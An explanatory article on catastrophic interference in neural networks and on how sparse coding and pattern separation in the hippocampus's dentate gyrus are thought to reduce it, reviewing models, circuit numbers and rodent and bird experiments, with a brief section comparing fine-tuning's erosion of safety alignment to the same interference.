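# Pattern separation and sparse coding as defenses against catastrophic interference

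## Why learning something new can erase something old

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. It happens because a network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, so changing them to learn a new item also changes its responses to old ones. Psychologists described the problem at the end of the 1980s in networks of about a hundred units, and it persisted as networks grew. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an overview of the field, deep networks that rival people in other ways "almost completely lack" the ability to learn one thing after another.

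One family of defenses keeps the internal codes for different items from overlapping. Neuroscientists use the term pattern separation for a transformation whose outputs overlap less than its inputs. A common way to achieve it is sparse coding, in which only a small fraction of units is active for any input.

A learning system must change enough to learn new things but stay stable enough to retain what it has already learned. This tension is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, and catastrophic interference is an extreme failure of stability.

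### What a network stores, and where

A neural network consists of units and the connections between them. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight, which sets the strength and sign of one unit's effect on the next. In a simple network, an input layer receives the item, a hidden layer recodes it, and an output layer gives the answer. *Learning useful representations* defines the network's representation of an input as the pattern of activation across the hidden layer.

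Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, observed that networks with only input and output units map similar inputs to similar outputs. With a hidden layer, training can recode two similar inputs so that they produce quite different outputs.

A network learns by comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting its weights to reduce the error. In the simplest such learning rule, the delta rule, each weight changes by the product of the learning rate, the error at the receiving unit, and the activation of the sending unit. If the sending unit is silent, its activation is zero and the weight does not change. Every sparse-coding defense relies on this. *Learning in PDP Models*, a textbook chapter on parallel distributed processing (the 1980s name for this style of modelling), works through the rule in detail. Backpropagation extends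 the rule to hidden layers by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the error.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data, normally uses the same learning rule. That rule has no term for items outside the current training data, so it does not account for whether a weight is useful for an older item.

### The first demonstrations

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add in roughly the order in which a child might learn. The network, which had 28 input, 50 hidden and 24 output units, first learned the "ones" facts, the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, until it made no errors. It then learned the "twos" facts in the same way. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after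 a single pass through the twos, and to 30% after two passes. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed the sums in random order from the start, the same network learned them all. So the network could store both sets of facts, and the order of training caused the forgetting.

The input code helps explain the result. Three neighbouring units out of twelve represented each digit, and the codes for 1 and 2 shared two of those three units. Counting one unit for the plus sign, 1+5 and 2+5 shared six of their seven active input units but needed different answers.

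McCloskey and Cohen's second test copied a 1959 experiment on human memory, in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with new partners. People forgot the first list gradually and still recalled about half of it after mastering the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it gave any correct answers on the second. McCloskey and Cohen varied the number of hidden units, the learning rate and the target values, overtrained the first list, and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough to match the human results.

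Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the problem in a different task. He trained networks on items one after another, then tested whether they could tell studied items from new ones. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Further learning also often made them worse at telling studied and new items apart, whereas people get better at this with study.

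Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the alarm was excessive. They rebuilt the addition network and confirmed the collapse. Averaged over five runs, correct answers on 16 ones facts fell to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. To test whether the ones facts were really gone, they retrained the network on the ones together with a new set, the threes, reasoning that erased facts should take as long to learn as new ones. The network learned the ones faster than the threes over the first 25 passes, and after five passes its accuracy on the ones had risen from 12.5% to 97.5%. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that the collapse was due in large part to training in rigid blocks, which is little like how children learn, and that a little review would repair it.

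They have good evidence that some trace survived, but weaker evidence that it was large, because over those first five passes the network did about equally well on the threes, which it had never seen. Much of the quick recovery may have come from what the network had learned about addition in general. A remedy that depends on review also works only if somebody notices the loss and still has the old material.

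People can also show catastrophic interference. In *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995), subjects adapted to one set of movement conditions and then to another. They showed catastrophic interference in some cases and seemed immune in others. The experimenters took this as a sign that motor learning consolidates over time.

### How correcting one item moves another

The mechanism is easiest to see in the last layer of a network. Write φ(x) for the hidden representation of an item x, a list of activations, and w for the list of weights that lead from the hidden units to one output unit. The output is a linear readout of the representation:

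f(x) = w·φ(x)

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the entries in matching positions and add up the results. Now train on an item B whose right answer is t. The error is e = t − f(B), and the delta rule changes the weights by

Δw = η·e·φ(B)

where η is the learning rate. Item A plays no part in this step. Its answer moves all the same, because A uses the same weights:

Δf(A) = Δw·φ(A) = η·e·(φ(A)·φ(B))

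Only the last factor, the dot product φ(A)·φ(B), depends on A. It measures overlap, or how much the two representations use the same units. If it is zero, the representations are orthogonal and training on B cannot change the answer to A, however large the error or the learning rate.

The update changes the answer to B by η·e·(φ(B)·φ(B)). Correcting B completely in one step therefore requires η = 1/(φ(B)·φ(B)), and the answer to A then changes by the fraction (φ(A)·φ(B)) / (φ(B)·φ(B)) of that correction.

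Take A = (1,1,1,0) and B = (1,1,0,1). They share two active units, so φ(A)·φ(B) = 2, while φ(B)·φ(B) = 3. A full correction of B shifts A by two thirds of that correction. Suppose that the weights start at zero and the network first learns to answer +1 to A, which takes the weights to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). B now gets the answer 2/3 without any training on B. What happens next depends on what B needs:

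- If B's right answer is also +1, the head start was useful. The remaining correction is 1/3, and it moves A from 1 to about 1.22, still clearly a "yes".
- If B's right answer is −1, the correction is −5/3. Two thirds of that lands on A and drags it from 1 to about −0.11. One training step has wiped out what the network had learned about A.

If A = (1,0,0,0) and B = (0,0,1,0), their dot product is zero, so training on one doesn't change the answer for the other. This also means that training on A doesn't help with B, whose answer stays at 0 until B itself is trained.

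The overlap that causes interference also produces generalization, the extension of what a network has learned to items it has not met. Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, presented this as an advantage, because a weight change made for one concept automatically affects what the network has stored about other concepts with similar activity patterns. Overlap does harm only when the overlapping items need different answers. McClelland similarly ties catastrophic interference to the rapid learning of information that is inconsistent with prior knowledge. When the answers are compatible, new learning can even improve performance on old items. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) returned to McCloskey and Cohen's ones and twos and claims that a change of architecture can produce this improvement.

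One set of weights can serve both A and B despite their conflict. The setting (0, 0, 1, −1) answers exactly +1 to A and −1 to B. Training on B alone corrects only the answer to B, so nothing directs the weights to this setting. If training alternates between the two items, with a full correction each time, the answer to A after successive corrections of B is −0.11, 0.51 and 0.78, and it continues towards 1. This is why mixed training succeeded on the addition facts where training in blocks failed, and why McClelland's remedy is to interleave new material with old.

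The formula is exact for a linear readout from a fixed representation. In a deep network, training also changes the hidden layers, so φ changes too. For small steps, the same form still holds if we replace φ(x) with the gradient of the network's output for x with respect to all its weights, which measures how sensitive that output is to each weight. Two items can then interfere through any layer where they depend on the same weights, so low overlap in one layer protects only that layer.

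### From local to distributed codes

If overlap causes the interference, the choice of code matters. The simplest code uses one unit for each item, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. At the other extreme is a distributed representation, in which many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described theories of memory in the brain as traditionally stuck at these two extremes, with either one neuron per concept or a fully distributed, "holographic" store.

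A semi-distributed representation falls between local and fully distributed ones, using a small subset of the units for each item. In a sparse code, only a small fraction of units is active for any input, so a semi-distributed code over a large layer is usually sparse as well, and there is no agreed boundary between the two terms. Suppose that each item activates k randomly chosen units in a layer of 50, the size of McCloskey and Cohen's hidden layer. Two items then share k²/50 units on average, so fully correcting the output for one shifts the output for the other by an average of k/50 of that correction.

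| Code | Active units (of 50) | Average shift in another item | Distinct patterns available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | 25 | 50% | about 126 trillion |
| Semi-distributed | 10 | 20% | about 10 billion |
| Sparse | 3 | 6% | 19,600 |
| Local | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The local row does not show that two items either use different units and do not interact, or share a unit and cannot be told apart. A local code can represent only 50 items without two of them sharing a unit. Activating three units per item gives 19,600 patterns, with a small increase in overlap.

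Real representations are not random, which makes the second-to-last column less reassuring. Similar inputs tend to produce similar hidden patterns, so the pairs most likely to conflict, such as 1+5 and 2+5, overlap far more than the average. A useful defense has to separate exactly those pairs. *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* makes the strong claim that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap, and offers activation sharpening, an algorithm that trains a standard network to produce less of it. Less overlap also reduces the head start that B got from A, and researchers have measured this loss.

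### Values as the old learning

Developers train language models in stages. They first train the model at length on general text, then use safety alignment to train it to decline harmful requests. The developer or a customer may then fine-tune the model on, say, legal documents or computer code. Safety alignment is the usual measurable stand-in for a model's values. It corresponds here to the ones facts, and the new skill corresponds to the twos. A is now a harmful request that the model should refuse, B is an exercise in the new skill, and the shift in A again depends on how much the two overlap.

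Separation might protect a system's values while it learns new skills. That depends partly on whether trained networks keep value-relevant representations, which determine what a system aims at or refuses, apart from skill-relevant ones, which determine what it can do. It also depends on whether keeping later training out of the value-relevant part would preserve the behavior. One reason for caution is that, according to the formula, a refusal learned on one request carries over to a new request only through overlap. A value likewise needs overlap to govern a skill learned later. Perfect separation would leave the old value intact, but the new skill might then operate without it.

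## How the dentate gyrus is thought to separate similar inputs

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe of the mammalian brain, can store an event after one or a few exposures. Many of these events resemble each other, yet the hippocampus mostly avoids the interference that ruined the addition network. Theorists have looked for the reason in one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus.

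Signals from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, converge on the entorhinal cortex, the main entry point to the hippocampus. From there, fibers called the perforant path carry them to CA3, a region of the hippocampus that stores patterns, by two routes. Some fibers run directly to CA3. Others run to small neurons in the dentate gyrus called granule cells, which send their own fibers, the mossy fibers, to CA3. Most theories attribute pattern separation to the route through the granule cells.

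### The circuit in numbers

Most of the cell counts come from rats. According to *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus*, a rat has about a million granule cells and about 300,000 pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons) in CA3. By common estimates, granule cells outnumber the entorhinal cells that send them input by four or five to one.

This expansion separates similar inputs only if most granule cells stay silent. If every granule cell with some input fired, two similar inputs would activate nearly the same million cells. Most granule cells stay silent partly because they rest far below their firing threshold and fire only when many inputs arrive together. Active granule cells also excite inhibitory neurons, which suppress nearby granule cells, so strongly driven cells silence weakly driven ones.

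The resulting code is very sparse. In *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland and Goddard (1996) used recordings from rats to estimate that 7% of cells are active in the entorhinal cortex, 0.4% in the dentate gyrus and 2.5% in CA3. Neuroscientists also commonly cite 2–4% for the dentate gyrus. Counting every cell that fires during several minutes in one place gives a higher figure than estimating how many fire at a given moment.

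### Overlap by chance

Random patterns overlap, on average, by the same rule here as in the 50-unit hidden layer described earlier. If each pattern activates a random fraction a of N cells, a given cell belongs to both patterns with probability a². Two patterns therefore share a²N cells on average, which is a fraction a of the aN cells active in each.

In a layer of a million cells with 2% activity, two patterns of 20,000 active cells share 400 on average, or 2%. At the 0.4% activity that McClelland and Goddard used, two patterns of 4,000 cells share 16. At the entorhinal level of 7%, two patterns share 7% of their active cells. Reducing activity from 7% to 0.4% therefore cuts the average spillover from correcting one item to about a seventeenth.

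Similar inputs activate more of the same granule cells than unrelated inputs do, because a cell that received strong input from the first will receive most of that input again from the second and will probably fire again.

### From Marr to O'Reilly and McClelland

David Marr laid out the basic theory around 1970, showing that a network whose neurons connect strongly to one another can learn to reproduce a whole pattern from a fragment if the fragments are distinctive. Later theorists, including McNaughton and Morris in 1987 and Edmund Rolls, argued that a separating stage should come before the storing stage, and that the dentate gyrus was in the right place to do this. In 1992, Treves and Rolls worked out why CA3 would need two kinds of input. O'Reilly and McClelland calculated how much each stage separates patterns in *Hippocampal conjunctive encoding, storage, and recall* (1994).

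The starting point is Marr's idea of recoding an input by the combinations of elements it contains. McClelland and Goddard illustrate it with five letters drawn on a grid of 405 pixels, of which 112 (28%) are on. Each possible set of three pixels gets its own unit, which fires only if all three are on. The letters activate about 230,000 of the more than 10 million units, or 2%. If a second string shares 90% of its active pixels with the first, a unit activated by the first string also fires for the second only if all three of its pixels are shared, which happens about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. If units respond to combinations of R elements, an overlap of O in the input becomes about O^R in the output.

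A brain doesn't have room for a separate unit for every set of three inputs. In O'Reilly and McClelland's model, each unit instead receives connections from a random sample of the inputs, and a rule called k-winners-take-all keeps the k most active units and silences the rest. This rule models the effect of inhibitory neurons.

The pixel example shows why a small change in the input makes a larger change in the list of winners. If each unit has connections from 20 randomly chosen pixels, on average five or six of them will be on, and only about one unit in a hundred will have eleven or more on. If k is 1% of the layer, those units are the winners. When a tenth of the active pixels turn off and the same number of others turn on, a winner with exactly eleven active pixels loses one on average and gains about a third of one. More often than not it drops below the cut, and a unit that narrowly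 missed before takes its place.

Expansion matters because a large layer can keep only a small fraction of its cells active and still represent a detailed pattern. At one percent activity, a layer of a million cells has 10,000 active cells, but a layer of 200 has only two.

McClelland and Goddard report that random connections with k-winners-take-all separate about as well as combinations of order 3 to 5, with sparser output giving the higher values. The formula then gives these overlaps:

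| Overlap of the inputs | Overlap after recoding, R = 3 | Overlap after recoding, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |

Inputs that overlap by half are recoded into almost unrelated patterns, but inputs that overlap by 90% still share well over half of their active cells, far above chance. For 1+5 and 2+5 in the addition network, this recoding would cut the overlap from 86% to between 46% and 63%, reducing the interference but not eliminating it.

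In the models, separation depended mostly on how sparse the output was. The number of connections per unit had little effect, which surprised the modellers. A second stage adds to the effect of the first, so passing through the dentate gyrus on the way to CA3 separates patterns more than a single step could.

### Separation or loss

Measures of pattern separation usually compare the overlap between two input patterns with the overlap between the corresponding outputs. In *A Model of Pattern Separation by Single Neurons*, Löffler and Gupta (2022) define overlap as twice the number of shared active cells divided by the number active in one pattern plus the number active in the other. In their example, two inputs with four and five active cells share three, so their overlap is 0.67. The outputs have three and four active cells and share one, so their overlap is about 0.29. Löffler and Gupta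 call the percentage reduction in overlap, here 57%, the separation power.

Scores of this kind can also improve when a circuit loses information about its input. Bird, Cuntz and Jedlicka (2024), in *Robust and consistent measures of pattern separation based on information theory*, showed this by deleting spikes (the electrical pulses with which neurons signal) from simulated activity. One filter deleted spikes at random, with a probability they raised from 50% to 95%, and three others followed more structured rules. The standard measures typically improved as activity became sparser, even when almost all information about the input was gone. Some measures also changed with the width of the time window the analyst chose. Bird and colleagues propose scoring separation by how much information the output retains about the input, with an allowance for sparsity.

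Their criticism applies to the overlap formula too. O^R describes how different two outputs are, but not whether anything downstream could recover the inputs from them. One argument that the inputs could be recovered comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that studies how to rebuild a signal from few samples. If only K of N elements are active, a number of random samples proportional to K·log(N/K) is enough to recover the signal. With 4,000 of a million granule cells active, K·log(N/K) is about 22,000. CA3 has 300,000 cells, which may be enough even after multiplying by the constant of proportionality. Petrantonakis and Poirazi (2014), in *A compressed sensing perspective of hippocampal function*, propose that the entorhinal cortex, dentate gyrus and CA3 work in roughly this way. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that neurons carry out the decoding that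 the mathematics requires.

### A few strong synapses

The separated code still has to reach CA3, where it meets the direct input from the entorhinal cortex. The counts of connections are very lopsided. Each CA3 cell in the rat receives about 46 mossy fiber inputs, 3,600 direct perforant path inputs and 12,000 inputs from other CA3 cells. Multiplying these counts by McClelland and Goddard's activity levels gives the number active at once:

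| Input to one CA3 cell in the rat | Connections | Share of senders active | Active at once, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mossy fibers, from granule cells | 46 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Perforant path, from entorhinal cortex | 3,600 | 7% | 250 |
| Recurrent connections, from other CA3 cells | 12,000 | 2.5% | 300 |

Each granule cell contacts only about 15 CA3 pyramidal cells, but it contacts more inhibitory cells. *Astrocyte Role in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy and Development of Mossy Fiber Sprouting* reports 10–20 pyramidal cells and 30–50 inhibitory cells per granule cell.

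The mossy contacts are few but strong. They are made by "giant" boutons, swellings 4–10 micrometres across that release transmitter at many sites. *Glutamate Imaging Reveals Multiple Sites of Stochastic Release* describes these contacts as "detonating" synapses because they produce such large responses. McClelland and Goddard put the effect of one mossy fiber at up to 50 times that of one direct input.

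O'Reilly and McClelland found that variance in the mossy input, rather than its total strength, drives separation in CA3. By the numbers above, about 83% of CA3 cells have no active mossy fiber at a given moment, 15% have one, and 1.5% have two or more. If one mossy fiber counts for 50 direct inputs, the mossy fibers supply a CA3 cell with the equivalent of 9 direct inputs on average, against 250 from the perforant path. But the direct input varies little between cells, with a standard deviation of about 15 if the sending cells fire independently, while a single active mossy fiber adds 50. Leaving aside the recurrent connections, the 2.5% of CA3 cells that fire will therefore mostly be those with two active mossy fibers and those with one that also receive the most direct input. The sparse, separated dentate code thus largely determines which CA3 cells fire, although it provides a small part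 of their input. Many weak mossy fibers with the same total strength would add a similar amount to every cell, so they would have little effect on which cells fire.

### Why CA3 needs separated patterns

In these theories, CA3 stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between cells that fire together. When part of the pattern returns, the active cells excite the pattern's other cells, and the network recovers the whole pattern. This is called pattern completion.

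A network of eight cells can show how overlap between memories disrupts recall. If memory A uses cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and memory B uses cells 5, 6, 7 and 8, a cue that activates cells 3 and 4 excites only cells 1 and 2, and the network recalls all of A. If B instead uses cells 3, 4, 5 and 6, the same cue excites cells 1, 2, 5 and 6 equally, and the network recalls a blend of A and B.

Sparse coding also increases the number of patterns a network can store. In Treves and Rolls's analysis, the capacity of CA3 grows roughly in proportion to C / (a·ln(1/a)), where C is the number of recurrent connections per cell and a is the fraction of cells active. Reducing activity from 20% to 2% multiplies the capacity by about four. For the rat, with 12,000 connections per cell and 2% activity, the estimate is around 36,000 patterns. This estimate assumes that the patterns are unrelated, and similar events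 would not produce unrelated patterns in CA3 without an earlier stage to separate them.

Treves and Rolls also explained why the separating input, which reaches CA3 through the mossy fibers, has to be strong. Once CA3 has stored some patterns, its recurrent connections pull new activity towards them. A weak input that resembled an old memory would retrieve that memory when the animal needed to store a new one. The mossy fibers are strong enough to impose a new pattern despite this pull.

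Separation would hinder recall. A cue is usually an incomplete or altered version of the original, and the network should ignore the difference and return the old pattern, but separation would exaggerate the difference. O'Reilly and McClelland therefore described separation and completion as a trade-off. They suggested that the two routes into CA3 ease it because the route through the dentate gyrus dominates during storage and the direct route dominates during recall. McClelland and Goddard's analysis supported this, since CA3 completed patterns better when the model omitted the dentate input during recall. They thought that fixed firing thresholds might have nearly the same effect, because few granule cells would then respond to a partial cue.

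A later modelling paper, *How connectivity rules and synaptic properties shape the efficacy of pattern separation*, tested whether such rules hold in a biologically realistic network. In the simulations, inhibition among granule cells and the mossy synapses helped separation, while direct entorhinal input to CA3 shifted the network towards pattern completion.

Learning can also reduce pattern separation. Strengthening the synapses from active inputs to the winning cells makes those cells more likely to win again for similar inputs. In O'Reilly and McClelland's model, this increased the overlap between outputs unless a second process weakened the winners' synapses from silent inputs. With both processes, output overlap stayed very low until the inputs overlapped by about half.

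To recall a memory, the hippocampus must convert the CA3 pattern back into the entorhinal pattern that produced it. The relation between the two is essentially random, so the hippocampus has to learn the conversion. McClelland and Goddard propose that a neighbouring region, CA1, does this by linking the CA3 pattern to its own sparse version of the entorhinal pattern. In their first simulations, the recovered entorhinal pattern correlated with the original at 0.92 under optimistic assumptions and 0.65 under pessimistic ones. Starting from the pessimistic case, they raised the correlation to about 0.95 by wiring together cells that tended to fire together, with little loss of separation.

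### Newborn granule cells

The dentate gyrus is one of the few brain regions where new neurons form in adulthood, and modellers disagree about whether these neurons help it separate patterns.

Wiskott, Rasch and Kempermann proposed in 2006 that new cells protect the dentate gyrus itself from catastrophic interference. If granule cells retuned for each new environment, they would lose the code they had learned for old ones. They suggested that old cells keep their tuning and only new cells adapt, to represent features that the old code lacks. In a simple simulation, a network adapted this way without catastrophic interference.

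Becker's 2005 model deals with similar items rather than new environments. In the model, some granule cells are replaced over time, so two nearly identical events encoded at different times are processed by partly different sets of cells and receive different codes. In her simulations, memory capacity grew with the number of granule cells, and turnover in a layer of fixed size improved recall by reducing interference between very similar items. Turnover also means that the dentate gyrus can no longer reproduce its old code for an old event, but the risk to recall is small if recall runs mainly through the direct route to CA3.

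Other models suggest that young granule cells can make inputs less distinct. These cells are easier to excite than mature ones and respond to a wider range of inputs. Aimone, Wiles and Gage built these properties into a simulation in 2009 and found that young cells made the representations of events close together in time more alike, an effect they called pattern integration.

A rough calculation shows that a small number of young cells can greatly increase the overlap between patterns. If 2% of a million mature cells are active at a time, two random patterns of 20,000 cells share 400. Adding 20,000 young cells that each respond to half of all inputs gives each pattern 10,000 more active cells, 5,000 of which are shared. The overlap rises from 2% to 18%, although young cells make up only 2% of the layer.

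Sahay and colleagues argued that the same excitability could instead make the code sparser overall, because young cells that fire easily would drive inhibitory neurons harder and so silence more of the mature cells. Aimone's group held that young cells mainly serve to carry more information into memory. Bird and colleagues attribute part of the dispute to how separation is measured, since a score that ignores lost information will favour whichever mechanism silences the most cells. They also cite arguments that new cells separate only the most similar patterns, and others that new cells do all of the separating.

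Animal experiments have not settled the question either. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) lists studies in which neurogenesis made stored memories in mice less specific over time. Because this effect is on old memories, neurogenesis could still improve separation when a new memory forms.

### A fast store beside a slow one

A hippocampus that separated patterns perfectly would be a poor place to store everything, because without overlap, what it learned from one experience would not carry over to similar ones. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain therefore uses two learning systems. The hippocampus learns quickly, with sparse codes that barely overlap, while the neocortex learns slowly, with overlapping codes that capture what many experiences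 have in common.

David Rumelhart trained a small network on facts about living things, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly. During 500 passes through the facts, the network developed similar internal patterns for similar things. It learned to distinguish plants from animals first, and only later birds from fish and trees from flowers. After further training on one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the old ones, the network gave the sparrow a pattern close to those of the robin and the canary. This overlap let it answer other questions about sparrows, such as what they can do, without any training on them.

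Because of the same overlap, fast learning can damage what the network has already learned. McClelland and colleagues next taught the network about a penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they presented the penguin facts repeatedly on their own, the network learned them quickly but began to classify all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Mixing the penguin facts with everything else made learning much slower but caused hardly any damage.

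Slow, mixed learning needs something to hold the new fact in the meantime and present it again. In this theory, the hippocampus stores the event at once, then reinstates it in the neocortex many times, during later recall and probably during sleep. Each reinstatement changes the cortical connections slightly. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus and its surroundings can erase memories from the previous weeks or years, in severe cases 15 years or more, while leaving much older ones intact. In rats, groups of hippocampal neurons that fired together during exploration tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed, which also fits the theory. In 1995, there was little direct evidence that this replay reaches and changes the neocortex. Rolls and Treves proposed a similar division of labour based on the anatomy of CA3. *Pattern Completion and Pattern Separation Mechanisms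 in the Hippocampus* describes it as rapid, unstructured storage in the hippocampus and gradual building of knowledge in the neocortex.

McClelland and colleagues also considered giving a single network sparser patterns that overlap less, as several researchers were already doing. They accepted that this reduces catastrophic interference, but preferred two systems because a network with less overlap would share less knowledge between related items such as the robin and the sparrow.

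## Evidence for and against pattern separation in animals and people

The two-system theory needs a hippocampus that gives similar events codes that barely overlap. Experiments on whether it does so bear on three claims:

- The output of the dentate gyrus overlaps less than its input.
- Animals need the dentate gyrus to tell similar things apart.
- Separation protects old memories from new learning.

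Of the three claims, only the one about protection concerns catastrophic interference, and it has the least evidence. The three are easy to confuse because researchers use the term "pattern separation" loosely. Amer and Davachi (2023), in *Extra-hippocampal contributions to pattern separation*, note that it can mean either a change in neural activity or success at telling similar items apart, which also draws on other mental processes.

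### Comparing what goes in with what comes out

In 2007, Leutgeb and colleagues recorded from the dentate gyrus and CA3 of rats while changing a familiar enclosure in small steps. Even minimal changes greatly altered the firing of dentate cells. Largely the same granule cells were active in different versions of the enclosure, but they fired at different rates and in different places. Neuroscientists call this rate remapping. The models had predicted global remapping, in which a different set of cells becomes active.

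Whether rate remapping counts as separation depends on the measure. Suppose one cell fires 9 times in one enclosure and once in another, and a second cell does the reverse. Both cells are active in both enclosures, so a count of shared active cells gives complete overlap. But the dot product of the two codes is 18, compared with 82 for either code with itself. Under the delta rule, a full correction for one enclosure would therefore shift the answer for the other by 22% of that correction.

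These recordings also don't show where the change arises. The entorhinal cortex might already send different signals for the two enclosures, with the dentate gyrus simply passing them on. Madar, Ewell and Jones (2019) raise this objection in *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons*, pointing out that studies comparing the two regions recorded them at different times, from cells that were unlikely to be connected.

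Madar and colleagues controlled the input by stimulating the perforant path in slices of mouse brain with trains of electrical pulses, and recorded the spikes of single granule cells. Each set contained five trains with a chosen degree of similarity, and they repeated each train ten times. To compare two trains, they correlated the spikes in windows of 10 milliseconds. In all 102 sets recorded from 28 granule cells, the outputs were less correlated than the inputs, and the drop was largest for the most similar inputs.

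This is the most direct evidence that granule cells make their input less alike, because the experimenters knew exactly what the input was. But it concerns the timing of spikes in one cell, while the models concern which cells fire across a large population. The effect also shrank when Madar and colleagues used longer time windows. It isn't unique to the dentate gyrus either, since CA3 cells separated the spike trains they received from granule cells even more.

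Bird and colleagues' objection applies to such correlation scores, because a cell that dropped spikes at random would also lower them. Madar and colleagues analyzed the cells' noise, built a computer model, and concluded that simple randomness did not explain the result.

### The granule cells that did not come back

Deng, Mayford and Gage (2013), in *Selection of distinct populations of dentate granule cells in response to inputs*, followed granule cells from learning to recall, which neither experiment above did. They used mice engineered to make a lasting marker in neurons that are active during a chosen period. The drug doxycycline blocks the marking, so they could start it by taking the drug out of the food and stop it by putting the drug back. After a later experience, they stained the brain for proteins that recently active neurons make. A cell with both the marker and the stain had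 been active on both occasions.

Twelve mice explored a chamber for ten minutes on each of two days while the marking was on. Two days later they received a brief foot shock there, and the next day they returned for three minutes. They froze, which showed that they remembered. Eleven other mice that had explored an entirely different chamber before the shock froze much less. In another experiment, 21 mice explored the original chamber and received the shock. Ten then returned to it, while the other 11 entered a version with a curved wall and different smells and posters.

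To interpret the counts, Deng and colleagues compared them with chance. If 12% of all granule cells are active on the later visit, and earlier activity makes no difference, then 12% of the marked cells should be active too. The results were:

| Later visit compared with the marked one | Marked granule cells active again | Marked CA1 cells active again |
|---|---|---|
| Same chamber | At chance | Above chance |
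| Slightly altered chamber | Below chance | Above chance |
| Entirely different chamber | Below chance | At chance |

The altered chamber produced more separation than the models predict. The codes for the two similar chambers shared fewer cells than random patterns would. In *What's new is older*, a commentary on the experiment, Rangel and Eichenbaum (2013) take this as a sign that something actively suppresses the cells that encoded the earlier experience.

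The row for the same chamber complicates the case for pattern separation. If a set of granule cells represented that chamber, those cells should have been more likely than other cells to fire when the mouse came back. The CA1 cells were, but the granule cells were not. Low overlap between the codes for two different places is weaker evidence of pattern separation if the codes for two visits to the same place barely overlap either. The dentate code did carry some information about the chamber, because marked cells fired again more often in the original chamber than in the altered one, but it was far from stable.

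The theory can explain this if recall runs mainly through the direct route to CA3, as O'Reilly and McClelland proposed, because recall would then not need the original granule cells. In support, Deng and colleagues cite findings that dentate lesions impair the learning of spatial information but not its retrieval, and that mice can recall with a full set of cues when the connection from the dentate gyrus to CA3 is blocked. The theory also predicts that the original CA3 cells should become active again during recall. Deng and colleagues could not test this because their method marked too few cells in CA3.

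Rangel and Eichenbaum suggest that the dentate gyrus may treat even a repeated visit as a new event, which in a sense it is. They also note that no condition in the experiment reactivated a highly overlapping set of granule cells, so it is unclear what would.

The marking method may explain part of the result. In a preliminary test, 1.9% of granule cells were marked in mice that stayed in their home cage, against 6.9% in mice that explored the chamber. Over a quarter of the marks may therefore reflect activity in the home cage, and cells marked there were active again less often than chance when mice entered the chamber. If so, the cells that coded the chamber may have been active again somewhat more often than chance. Marks from the home cage did not hide the effect in CA1, so the two regions still differ.

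Experiments that control the marked cells weigh against the idea that recall bypasses them. In one that Colón and colleagues list, silencing marked granule cells with light during recall weakened the fear response. In another, reactivating them was enough to trigger it. Deng and colleagues also found that mice that reactivated more of their marked granule cells froze more, though the correlation was weak (0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation). The researchers suggest that recall may need only a mild increase, enough to release the old cells from suppression.

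Deng and colleagues' finding also conflicts with Leutgeb's, in which the same granule cells stayed active across environments. They offer several explanations. Leutgeb's recordings compared events minutes apart, while Deng's visits were three days apart, and recently active cells may be easier to reactivate for a short time. Electrodes may also pick up mainly young, excitable granule cells, which make up less than a tenth of the population. The stain shows which cells were active but not how they fired, so it would miss rate remapping.

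### Barcodes in a food-caching bird

In chickadees, a sparse, well-separated code reappears at recall. These birds hide thousands of food items and later find them from memory, so each act of hiding creates a memory at a known moment. Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus while chickadees hid sunflower seeds in an arena with 128 covered sites (*Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, 2024). In half of the sessions, the birds hid between 68 and 149 seeds.

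Most excitatory neurons fell silent while a bird hid a seed. A typical neuron fired below its average rate during 93% of these events, but during the rest it produced some of its largest bursts. Each event therefore had its own small set of strongly active cells, which Chettih and colleagues call a barcode.

The same neurons also carried a conventional place code, which is similar for nearby locations. Chettih and colleagues scaled their correlations so that the correlation between neural activity on two ordinary visits to the same site was 1. For two acts of hiding at the same site it was about 4.5, but for acts of hiding at sites five centimetres apart it was no higher than the place code alone would produce. When a bird retrieved a seed, its neural activity correlated with that site's barcode at 3.0, compared with 0.55 when it only visited the site and 0.25 when it retrieved a seed from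 the adjacent site.

Barcodes also differed between occasions at the same site. Activity during a retrieval matched the barcode of the most recent hiding better than those of earlier hidings, even when 45 minutes had passed. This suggests that a barcode labels an event and not just a place. It could therefore work like a hash code, an arbitrary identifier that a computer uses to find a record quickly.

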